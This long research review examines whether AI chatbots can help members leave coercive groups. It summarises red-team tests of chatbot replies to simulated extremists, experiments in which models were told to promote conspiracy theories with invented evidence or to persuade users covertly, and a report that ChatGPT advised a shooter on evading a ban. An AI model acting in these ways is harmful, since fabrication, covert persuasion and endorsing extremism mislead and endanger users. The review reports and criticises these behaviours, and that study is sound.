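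Beliefs can keep their hold on people who are already out of the group. Joanne, another of Ransom's interviewees, was still a firm believer when the Witnesses expelled her in 2013, and she meant to return. By the time of her interview, she had lost her fear of Armageddon and no longer wanted to return. Sophie tried five times to get reinstated before she researched the religion and stopped trying. For people like these, a debunking dialogue might be more useful once they are out than before, since it could help them stay out. Even then, an AI can point out that 1975 passed without Armageddon, but it can't prove that Armageddon will never come.

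However, members may already have doubts. CREST found that people who leave extremist groups are invariably disillusioned with something, but that disillusionment doesn't necessarily lead them to leave. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, describes Islamic State members who turned against the group without any programme, some of them as soon as they joined. Most of the former members in Langone's larger survey left without help. If many members already have doubts, using AI to create more addresses the wrong problem.

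To leave, members may need a relationship with someone outside the group. Among far-right extremists who had never been to prison, Jensen and Simi found that the one necessary condition for leaving was a good relationship with somebody from a group they had been taught to despise, typically a racial or religious minority. This fits Stein's account of a safe attachment outside the group, which a chatbot's list of facts cannot replace. For extremists who had been to prison, disillusionment helped them leave only in combination with something practical, such as a job, a course, drug rehabilitation or psychiatric care.

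### When doubt is dangerous

People who doubt tend to show it. Ebaugh found that everyone she studied showed signs of dissatisfaction at some point, often before they had decided anything. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, the elders can treat a member who voices disagreement with doctrine as having resigned, and the congregation immediately shuns that person. The organisation officially denies shunning people who leave, according to The Rooster, but relatives and friends were shunning all six of Ransom's interviewees. Sue compared it to everyone she knew boarding a jumbo jet that went down over the Atlantic, except that "there was no closure because everyone was still living their lives".

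Doubting the group can cause distress before anyone else notices the doubt. One respondent to the Victorian questionnaire had a breakdown when they started researching the group, largely because they knew that for someone who wakes up "there is no way out". In the same questionnaire, 82% reported pressure to stay or fear of punishment for leaving. The fear is often justified. Of the 103 people who told Dave and colleagues about obstacles to leaving, 40 had experienced stalking or harassment by the group and 26 had received threats. CREST identified five studies in which extremists feared for their safety if they left. ICSVE reports that committed Islamic State prisoners threaten fellow inmates who denounce the group.

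Members may also have nowhere to live and no money of their own. In Dave's survey, 83% of those who answered questions about money had done unpaid work for the group, and 30% of those asked about recovery named housing as a key element. Professional help can also be poor. In *Piecing Everything Together Again*, Murphy, Holt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 former Witnesses in Britain about the support they needed. Humanists UK reports in *Groundbreaking study exposes hidden struggles of ex-Jehovah's Witnesses in the UK* (2025) that professionals' lack of understanding often made their difficulties worse. Humanists UK has an interest in this finding because it collaborated on the research and runs a support programme for people who leave such religions.

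Having company when leaving seems to make a large difference. John, the youngest of Ransom's interviewees, stopped attending services at the same time as his mother and brother. He lost his father, sister and grandparents, but said that he, his mother and his brother "grew stronger". Joanne, who had no support when the Witnesses expelled her, said she had lost everything. Two cases can't settle the matter, and expulsion is harder than a planned departure. But it would be reckless to assume that a member who has just lost her faith in a conversation with a chatbot will have the kind of support John had.

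These risks don't justify keeping the truth from members. The group imposes the penalty, and a helper who withheld information to protect someone from it would be limiting what they can know, which is one of the five marks of control. The danger depends on the person's circumstances. Someone who lives with sympathetic parents can voice doubts at less risk than someone whose landlord, employer and husband all belong to the group. She may need somewhere to go before she needs arguments against the group's beliefs, or at least a way to keep her doubts private until she has somewhere to go.

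### Reaching a chatbot from inside

A debunking dialogue takes about eight minutes, a device and some privacy, and many members of coercive groups don't have all three. In Dave's survey, 64% of those asked said their group had deprived them of privacy, 88% had lacked free time or recreation, and 86% had faced limits or bans on books, television, music or films. More than half had to account for time they did not spend on the group. In Victoria, 56% of the questionnaire's respondents reported surveillance or monitoring, and the Parliament of Victoria inquiry's final report lists digital surveillance among the methods of control described to the inquiry.

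Neither survey asked about chatbots, so we don't know how many groups forbid them or read members' conversations. A group that bans outside books would probably ban ChatGPT too. Unlike a spoken conversation with a friend, a chat can also stay in an account's history, where a husband or a group leader with the password could find it.

Some members would not know what to ask. A respondent in Victoria described leaving with "no idea how to find information to educate myself". People who grow up in a group may never have learned to compare sources, and half of the people in Dave's survey were born or raised in theirs.

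Access varies a great deal. Sophie and Claire both found support in Facebook groups for former Witnesses, but only after they had left. A far-right activist who lives alone and spends his evenings online can open a chatbot whenever he likes. A chatbot can therefore most easily reach members whose groups watch them least, people who have already left, and people who are attracted to a movement but have not yet joined.

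## How do chatbots respond to people drawn to extremism?

Someone who asks a chatbot why migrants refuse to integrate may get a long correction, friendly agreement or advice to buy guns, depending on the chatbot. Unlike the model in the debunking experiments, the chatbots people use at home aren't instructed to argue against false beliefs, and an angry or lonely person may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

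In July 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published a test of ten chatbots. Britain's AI Security Institute funded the test.

### Ten chatbots and two analysts

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) had two analysts pose as users of ten chatbots. Six were mainstream general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI), three were companion chatbots (Character.AI, Replika and Nomi), and the tenth was Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social media platform known for its far-right users.

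The conversations dealt with antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, and simulated three phases of radicalisation:

- **Priming.** The user is curious or aggrieved but not yet extremist, and asks, for example, why women get all the breaks.
- **Reinforcement.** The user already holds extremist views and wants agreement, for example that Britain won't be safe for children if mass migration continues.
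- **Behavioural escalation.** The user wants to act, and asks for "concrete steps" to stop "demographic suicide".

Each analyst held a separate ten-prompt conversation with each chatbot for every combination of ideology and phase, producing 180 replies per chatbot and 1,800 in all. The first two prompts were fixed. For the rest, the analysts had a script but could improvise, and they pressed harder where a chatbot accepted a harmful claim or contradicted itself. Both analysts classified every reply by what it did, such as refuting the user, changing the subject or agreeing, and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). The table counts scores of 4 and 5 as high risk.

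| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies (of 180) | Agreed without challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 | 16% |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | 49% |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | 42% |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 | 24% |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 | 19% |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | 21% |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 | 3–7% |
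| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 | 3–7% |
| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 | 3–7% |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 | 3–7% |

Arya's figure in the last column is low only because three-quarters of its replies went beyond agreement and actively encouraged the user's extremism, often by adding conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned. This rate was highest, at 97%, in the priming phase, when the user was only curious. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes one reply about migrant crime: "Arm your household now." Arya also suggested a patrol of "trusted White men". However, Dukić and colleagues found that no chatbot encouraged violence outright and that even Arya recommended legal means. Gab's app has been in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026.

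The nine mainstream chatbots did far better. About 55% of their replies actively challenged the user, and only 54 of 1,620, or one in 30, were high risk. But each conversation contained ten replies, so there was an average of one high-risk reply for every three conversations. Nomi and Gemini produced 36 of the 54.

### Are companions worse?

Companion chatbots had an average risk score of 2.0, and about 6% of their replies were high risk. Mainstream general-purpose chatbots averaged 1.5, with 2% of replies high risk. The companions' replies were much shorter, averaging 61 words instead of 393, and often ended with a friendly question. Only 3% of the companions' replies combined a refutation with detailed guidance or sources of support.

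Part of this gap may come from the test setup. The researchers configured the companions as friends with traits such as "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal". Real users might well choose the same traits, but these traits probably make a companion more likely to agree. The sample also had only three companions, so one bad product makes a big difference. Nomi alone produced two-thirds of the companions' high-risk replies, while Character.AI had a lower average risk than Gemini or Meta AI. Dukić and colleagues advise caution about the comparison for the same reason, and they want regulators to classify chatbots by how they work and how people use them rather than by company labels.

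Warmth in itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A chatbot can tell a man that his divorce sounds painful without agreeing that feminism caused it. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings in 43% of its replies, nearly three times as often as Nomi, yet none of its replies was high risk. Across all the chatbots, 39% of the replies that offered counterarguments acknowledged the user's feelings, compared with only 4% of those that encouraged extremism.

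### Ten prompts later

The average risk score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose the most, from 1.4 to 2.9, and accounts for about a third of the average rise. In one conversation that Tech and Social Cohesion quotes, Nomi began by rejecting the user's misogyny and ended with "I will no longer defend feminism."

To explain the rise in scores, Dukić and colleagues suggest that a model's early cautious answers may lose influence as the conversation gets longer, or that its training may reward it for matching what users want. The analysts were also free to press on any weakness they found, so later prompts were probably harder than earlier ones, and some of the rise may not be due to length. Still, Claude's score did not change under the same treatment and Grok's rose by only 0.1, so a chatbot doesn't have to give way to this kind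 of pressure.

The researchers expected stronger safeguards when a user talked about acting, but the average risk was much the same in all three phases (1.8, 1.6 and 1.7). The share of replies that combined a refutation with detailed guidance or support fell from 45% in the priming phase, when the user was only curious, to 36% in the escalation phase, when the user wanted to act.

Claude was the only chatbot that consistently de-escalated. This judgement rests mainly on what it wrote, because its average score was already close to the minimum of 1 and couldn't fall much further. In one conversation, it recognised the path the user seemed to be on and suggested constructive things to do and talking to people the user trusted. The last suggestion may matter most, since a safe relationship outside a movement seems to help people leave it.

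The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran a different test, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of ten chatbots would help plan an attack and that only Claude "reliably discouraged" it. ChatGPT was presumably among the eight, although it had no high-risk replies in the ISD test. A chatbot that argues well against hatred can apparently still give practical help to someone who hides their motives better.

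### What the scores measure

Conspiracy theories were the most common kind of harm in high-risk replies, but 104 of the 121 cases came from Arya. The mainstream chatbots encouraged political action just as often as they produced conspiracy theories, with 17 cases of each. Political action here includes lawful protest and local organising, and whether that counts as harm depends a good deal on the cause. Some replies in conversations about women were a clearer failure, because they pointed the user to the influencer Andrew Tate or to Men Going Their Own Way, an online movement of men who avoid women, and so could give someone who had only a grievance a group to join.

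The test shows how chatbots responded to certain prompts and how experts rated those responses. Researchers wrote all the users' messages, so it did not measure a change in any real person. Some of the opening prompts were leading questions ending in "don't you think?", and nobody knows how closely they resemble what radicalised people type. A firm refutation that scores 1 might persuade a real user, or it might lead him to use Arya instead. The results also apply to particular versions, such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may behave differently.

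The Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies that began after the 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques, has since tested 11 chatbots. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that an AI plays the vulnerable user and a panel, including practitioners who work with people leaving extremism, checks that the scenarios are realistic. This should make the prompts more lifelike, but the tests still don't involve a person whose mind could change.

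### Tools meant to help

When a chatbot from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google detects a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, the New Zealand startup ThroughLine refers the user to a nearby human-run service from its list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes the company's plan to add violent extremism. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, expects the tool to combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services.

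In April 2026 ThroughLine was testing the tool and had no release date, and it doesn't seem to have launched since. Reuters reported that extremist users of ChatGPT "will be directed" to the tool, but Taylor described it only as "something that we'd like to move toward". OpenAI confirmed that it works with ThroughLine but would not say more. ThroughLine has shown that it can maintain a large directory of helplines, but not that someone attracted to a violent movement would accept a referral or that the service would know how to respond.

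The French organisation CAPRI, which set up a listening service in 2015 for families worried about a relative's radicalisation, already runs a chatbot. Champion (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* that the chatbot draws on anonymised past requests, research and official guides. It makes no diagnoses and refers anyone who needs a professional assessment to a suitable service. About 50 people use it each month, and CAPRI thinks about a fifth of them genuinely need help.

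That is about ten people a month. The service may be very useful to a family that gets through to a psychologist, and sorting requests could save staff time. The figures don't show how many people followed up a referral or whether any family restored contact with a relative. CAPRI's anonymity makes this harder to find out, but is probably also one reason people dare to write. Because the service was designed for families, its chatbot may never talk to the person they are worried about.

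In 2025, the American company Mythos Labs gave 52 former militants access to its chatbot, Aldous, on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. They had belonged to Islamic State or one of two Southeast Asian groups, and were already in rehabilitation programmes in Indonesia and the Philippines. According to the company's internal data, 61% were at lower risk after three months and none were at higher risk. There was no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the rehabilitation programmes. Aldous also generates risk assessments for staff, and if the 61% comes from those, it is not an independent measure of the chatbot's effect.

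Participants knew that program staff could read their conversations, so they had good reason to sound reformed. Still, 80% chose to talk to Aldous. One former Islamic State fighter said he chatted with it "as if he were my friend". That may have helped him, but Champion, who has worked with people convicted of terrorism, warns that such attachment can turn into dependence.

Researchers on a publicly funded project in Austria are consulting practitioners before they deploy a chatbot. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with people who work in violence prevention, youth work and deradicalisation. (P/CVE stands for preventing and countering violent extremism.) The practitioners all agreed that a chatbot should help people form human relationships, not replace them. They feared that covert use would feel like manipulation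 or surveillance, and that someone who discovered too late that they had been talking to an AI might never seek help again.

The workshops also showed that organisations and regions handle first contact and risk assessment differently, so a chatbot has no agreed procedure to follow. Blasiak would restrict chatbots to early, low-risk cases. The project has shown what practitioners want and fear, but it has no results yet from the people they might help.

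### Refuse, ban, refer or report?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of conversations about violence. It did not tell the police, although Windeler and Rice note that its safety team had recommended doing so.

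A company that sees such conversations can refuse to continue, ban the user, refer them to human help or report them to the police. It can also combine these responses. For example, a chatbot could decline to discuss weapons but keep talking about the user's anger and suggest a counsellor, while the company's staff decide whether to call the police. Nobody has measured how each choice affects users' trust, so the last column below is a judgement.

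| Choice | What it can do | Main weakness | Probable effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Withhold dangerous information | The user can rephrase or go elsewhere | The user may stop raising the subject |
| Ban | End access to one account | The user can open another or change products | The user may feel rejected and more aggrieved |
| Refer | Put the user in touch with a person | The user may ignore it, or the service may be poor | Small loss if the offer is open and voluntary |
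| Report | Alert someone who can intervene | Many reports may concern harmless people | Large loss, also among people never reported |

Refusal is easiest to defend when a user wants practical details. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises OpenAI's plans to restrict information about past mass attacks for everyone and to end some chats in which a user fixates on violence. Restricting the information takes little away from a troubled user, but ending the chat may cut off the only conversation in which that user has admitted to violent thoughts. Taylor told Reuters that if an AI shuts down the conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened". He has an interest in saying this because his company sells referrals, but he is probably right.

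In the ISD test, Meta AI refused or changed the subject in 36% of its replies, and Replika did so in 28%. Replika once responded to a prompt accusing Jews of complicity in crimes in Gaza by thanking the user for a pair of jeans. Dukić and colleagues gave evasive replies an average risk score of 1.9, compared with 1.2 for refutations with detailed guidance. This is weak evidence against refusal, because the best score on their scale is only for replies that are neutral and factual or clearly discourage harm, and replies that change the subject seldom meet either criterion.

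Deciding when a chatbot should refuse is also hard. Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that human judges often disagreed about where risk begins. Her team failed a chatbot on a conversation when most judges did. Many people who vent to a chatbot will never hurt anyone, and after a refusal, they may conclude that only extremists will listen.

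**Banning** the Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT failed. Dukić and colleagues point out that the ban left the shooter free to use other AI models and offered no help that might have prevented the attack. It may not even have kept the shooter off ChatGPT, which reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). A ban can still make sense to take a tool away from someone who is abusing it, but the company also loses sight of a person it has just judged dangerous.

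**Referral** is the response closest to what exit counsellors and Exit Sweden do, because the user can accept or decline it. Dukić and colleagues want companies to build referral routes for people who are not an imminent threat. The AI researcher Henry Fraser told Reuters that success may depend on follow-up and on the relationships a tool directs people to. Where no exit programme exists, a referral may lead only to a general helpline. Someone determined to attack a school might ignore a referral, so it can't be the only safeguard against imminent violence.

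**Reporting to the police** might have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, though nobody can know what the police would have done. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for this number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without knowing how many users OpenAI considered reporting, or how many of those reported were dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027.

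False alarms are difficult to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detection system that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other users will still flag about 10,000 harmless people, who make up 99% of everyone flagged. Human reviewers can clear many of them, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

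Dukić and colleagues propose that the law allow or require reports only when there is a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, much as doctors may break confidentiality in narrowly defined cases. This threshold seems sensible, partly because a company can explain it to users in advance. Most of the former militants talked to Aldous even though they knew staff would see what they wrote, but they were in a rehabilitation programme and may have felt they had little choice.

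A mistaken report could be especially damaging for a member of a coercive group. A police visit after a private conversation would seem to confirm the leaders' warnings about outsiders, as an abduction by deprogrammers would. It could also show the group that the member had been talking to someone outside.

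## Can the same persuasion mislead people or leave them reliant on AI?

Researchers told the AI in the debunking experiments to argue against conspiracy theories. Changing a few words in its instructions could have made it argue for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They first published three of the four experiments, with 2,724 people, in January 2026 under another title.

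### Arguing for the conspiracy

People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. These participants were less committed than the believers in the debunking experiments. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed.

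The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o. One participant initially rated the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49. The model agreed with the claim and made up evidence for it, and the participant's rating rose to 99. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the rating fell to 10.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points, for each model that mostly followed its instructions.

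| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | Claims rated false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. Removing the safeguards hardly mattered, because standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. None of the experiments had a control group, but a general drift in ratings couldn't explain why they moved in both directions.

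Arguing for the truth did work better in some ways. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations against the theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while conversations for it raised that share by at most nine. This may be because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

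In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and thought its arguments were stronger. Trust in AI also rose slightly more after conversations with the promoting AI, although in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the debunking AI received the higher ratings. The analysis doesn't explain this reversal, so it isn't clear that people like a misleading AI better. More worryingly, even though the promoting AI had made things up, participants in the first two experiments rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased.

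In the first experiment, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. But the conditions were ideal. Participants first read that the AI had probably misled them, the correcting model had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions, and the correction began within minutes. Someone using a chatbot supplied by a coercive group would have none of these advantages.

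### Misleading with true facts

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction cut the rise in belief by nearly two-thirds but left the debunking effect about as large as before.

The instruction worked partly because the model didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. Often it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Across that 15%, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had when free to lie.

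That is still a lot of persuasion, given that an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true. Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief rose by about 11 points in the first two experiments and five in the third.

Misleading people with true statements is usually called paltering. Suppose a sect's chatbot tells a doubting member that three of the people who left last year have since been in hospital. This is true but misleading, because 40 others are well and one of the three had broken a leg playing football. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts when they have a goal, draws on older research which found that people can reach different judgements from equivalent descriptions. The order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affected how people interpreted them.

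Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than the other models, although its share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok. This fits the results on accurate claims, but it doesn't prove that lying is unnecessary, because the models differ in many other ways.

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince. Newer models may rank differently, but a company can evidently build a capable model that is hard to use for misleading people.

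### Can people tell when an AI is wrong?

People often can't tell when an AI is misleading them unless somebody gives them the correct answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In some conditions, the adviser was an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, this AI persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an AI that was always right. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

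The questions were puzzles with little at stake, and people may be harder to fool about their own lives. But a coercive group can take away feedback. If the group allows the search, a member can look up whether the flag on the moon had a rod in it, but she can't safely test a warning that people who leave fall ill, because testing it directly would mean leaving.

### AI against champion debaters

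AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026, first published in June), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. Relative to a non-political chat, AI moved opinions by about 14 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the questions and researched them in advance. Even after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinions by only 9.7 points.

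AI's lead seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

This fits the finding in *Just the Facts* that debunking works mainly through facts, but claims don't have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

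Persuasion also affected what people did, at least when the stakes were far lower than in leaving a community. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave 21p more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7p more.

Most of the effect on opinions was gone when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the debunking experiments, the effect had barely declined after two months, but nobody checked at five months or later. Conspiracy beliefs may not return as easily as political opinions.

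The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A group leader has that kind of trust, and a sister may too.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A chatbot can also try to persuade people without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had American voters use it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without that instruction. At the end, one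 of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The researchers worked out the yes-or-no figures after the experiment, and the single percentage point could easily be zero.

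Hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the argument. Even the people who did see it shifted their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. The hidden messages were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject compared with 212 in the open conversation.

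Timing made the gap look larger. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest, while some of the hidden messages were weeks old. The hidden messages had a larger effect among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the day before the measurement, but it was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

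Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A helper who slips doubts about a group into chats about cooking or homework should expect little effect and some loss of goodwill.

The results are less reassuring about a group that runs its own chatbot. The hidden instruction was weak because it had to avoid suspicion. A sect can openly use its chatbot to teach doctrine, and members would bring up the subject themselves. They might also have no other chatbot to compare it with. Using the sect's chatbot would be more like having the open conversation every day, and neither experiment tested repeated open persuasion.

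### Does AI help weaken people's own judgement?

Even an accurate AI might do harm if people rely on it to decide what is true and stop judging for themselves. This is different from emotional dependence, which means needing a chatbot for comfort, though one person could have both problems.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. After that, they judged new items without help.

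People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI than before they used it. On the new items, their unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, and people recognised real news about as well as before. Rani and colleagues conclude that persuasive AI may undermine people's ability to detect misinformation.

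That conclusion is too strong. As the researchers acknowledge, the study had no comparison group doing the same tasks for a month without AI, so nobody can tell whether the AI caused the decline. Participants may have got bored by the third session, or the last batch of fakes may have been harder to spot. Each person judged only four new items after using the AI in each session, so a fall of 15.3 points means an average of about 0.6 fewer correct answers. The results also exclude 28 people who dropped out and 10 who failed attention checks.

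The significant decline was on items that people judged immediately after using the AI. Accuracy at the start of sessions, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the beginning of the study, but that difference could be due to chance. This looks more like a slump after each conversation than a lasting loss of skill. Still, the results suggest that people learned little, since a month of expert explanations should otherwise have improved their unaided scores.

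The 21-point gain is also a best case, because the researchers had removed the six news items that their system got wrong. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. That is good if the AI is right, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that many people would also follow an AI that was wrong.

Participants' own comments are hard to interpret. By the end, one wrote that the AI had checked the stories, "so I was fairly passive in this process". The paper uses this comment to illustrate both people who grew sceptical of the AI and people who became dependent on it. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards, without help. But the researchers tested many conversation styles on a small number of conversations, so some would look useful by chance.

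Larger experiments with proper comparison groups make the general worry about reliance more credible. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people doing arithmetic and reading comprehension. Those who had used AI and then lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. These tests came soon after short periods of use, so they don't show lasting damage either.

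In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) describes a better test of fact-checking. One group would see the AI's verdict first, another would judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, a third would practise checking claims without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Trattner also reviews studies in other fields, which have mixed results. In school mathematics, a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused. One experiment on decision-making found no later loss of skill.

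A single eight-minute debunking dialogue probably carries little risk of making someone reliant on AI. The risk is greater for a former member who grew up in a group where leaders decided what was true, and who now asks a chatbot instead. The chatbot's answers may be much better than the leaders' were, but if she never learns to check them, she will be just as unable to tell when they are wrong.

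### Who chooses the belief?

In the two-way experiments, each participant chose the theory and the researchers chose which side the AI would take. Outside an experiment, whoever writes the AI's instructions can choose both. A government could label a minority religion extremist and have a chatbot argue its members out of it. A sect could use the same method to win back members with doubts, or to convince them that their parents' concern is bigotry. An instruction to be accurate would only partly restrain the government or the sect, and either could leave it out.

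Even if the AI argues only against false beliefs, somebody has to decide which beliefs are false. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* acknowledges that some suspected plots may turn out to be real, and expresses the hope that debunking would then fail. But a government has the strongest motive to debunk accusations against itself when they are true.

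AI companies have a similar power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories would hinder a sect leader, but it also means OpenAI decides which arguments users can get from it.

The case for consent starts with the fact that persuasion changes the person who would otherwise judge whether the conversation was worth having. Someone who asks a chatbot about household bills hasn't agreed to let it try to change their political views. To consent, people need to know that the AI will try to change their mind, on what subject and on whose behalf, and they must be able to stop without penalty. Participants in the eight-week experiment at least knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A prisoner whose release depends on showing progress can't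 refuse freely, even if the staff explain everything.

Freedom of thought protects even mistaken beliefs. If being wrong were enough to justify pressure or trickery, anyone who felt certain could use them on anyone who disagreed. Deprogrammers reasoned much this way when they treated a captive's refusal to listen as a symptom.

Most research on AI persuasion doesn't examine whether people find it legitimate. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge the use of AI in political campaigns. Its subtitle refers to "persuasion and AI penalties". But public disapproval wouldn't be enough to establish that a particular use is wrong.

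The best reply to these objections is that arguing openly and accurately respects people's consent and freedom of thought, because it gives them reasons they can examine and reject, as friends do when they disagree.

The debunking results give this reply some support, because belief still fell when people knew the AI's aim in advance. Warnings can help people resist persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that AI can present information selectively and that people can instruct it to persuade or manipulate. Some also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue. Ideally, such openness would weaken misleading arguments more than honest ones, but showing that would take an experiment that tests both.

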